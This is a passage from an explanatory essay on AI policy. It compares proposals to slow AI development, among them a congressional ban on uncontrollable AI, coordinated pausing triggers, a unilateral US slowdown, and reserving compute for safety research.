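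Some critics consider any rule about pace too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would not require measuring a multiplier, but someone would still have to decide which systems are too powerful. Amodei answers that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

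The worry about rivals also applies to a trigger. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that whenever one developer finds dangerous capabilities, the others pause related work. But AI Futures Project notes that voluntary agreements among companies are fragile, since a single defection could restart the race. It thinks the United States could begin slowing down alone, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. If China were about to take the lead, American companies could speed up again. This plan depends on the American lead being as large as the group estimates, and on officials noticing in time if it shrinks.

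AI Futures Project also recommends trying the measures now on a small scale, for example by reserving 5% to 20% of compute for safety research, so that companies and auditors learn how to apply them before they need stricter ones.

People who disagree about how fast AI will accelerate could still agree on a trigger. Those who don't expect much acceleration should expect the rule to burden them little, and those who fear rapid acceleration get a commitment before it happens. IFP makes a similar argument for setting concrete thresholds. The argument is more likely to persuade legislators than the leading companies, because a company that expects its own research to accelerate also expects the rule to apply to it.
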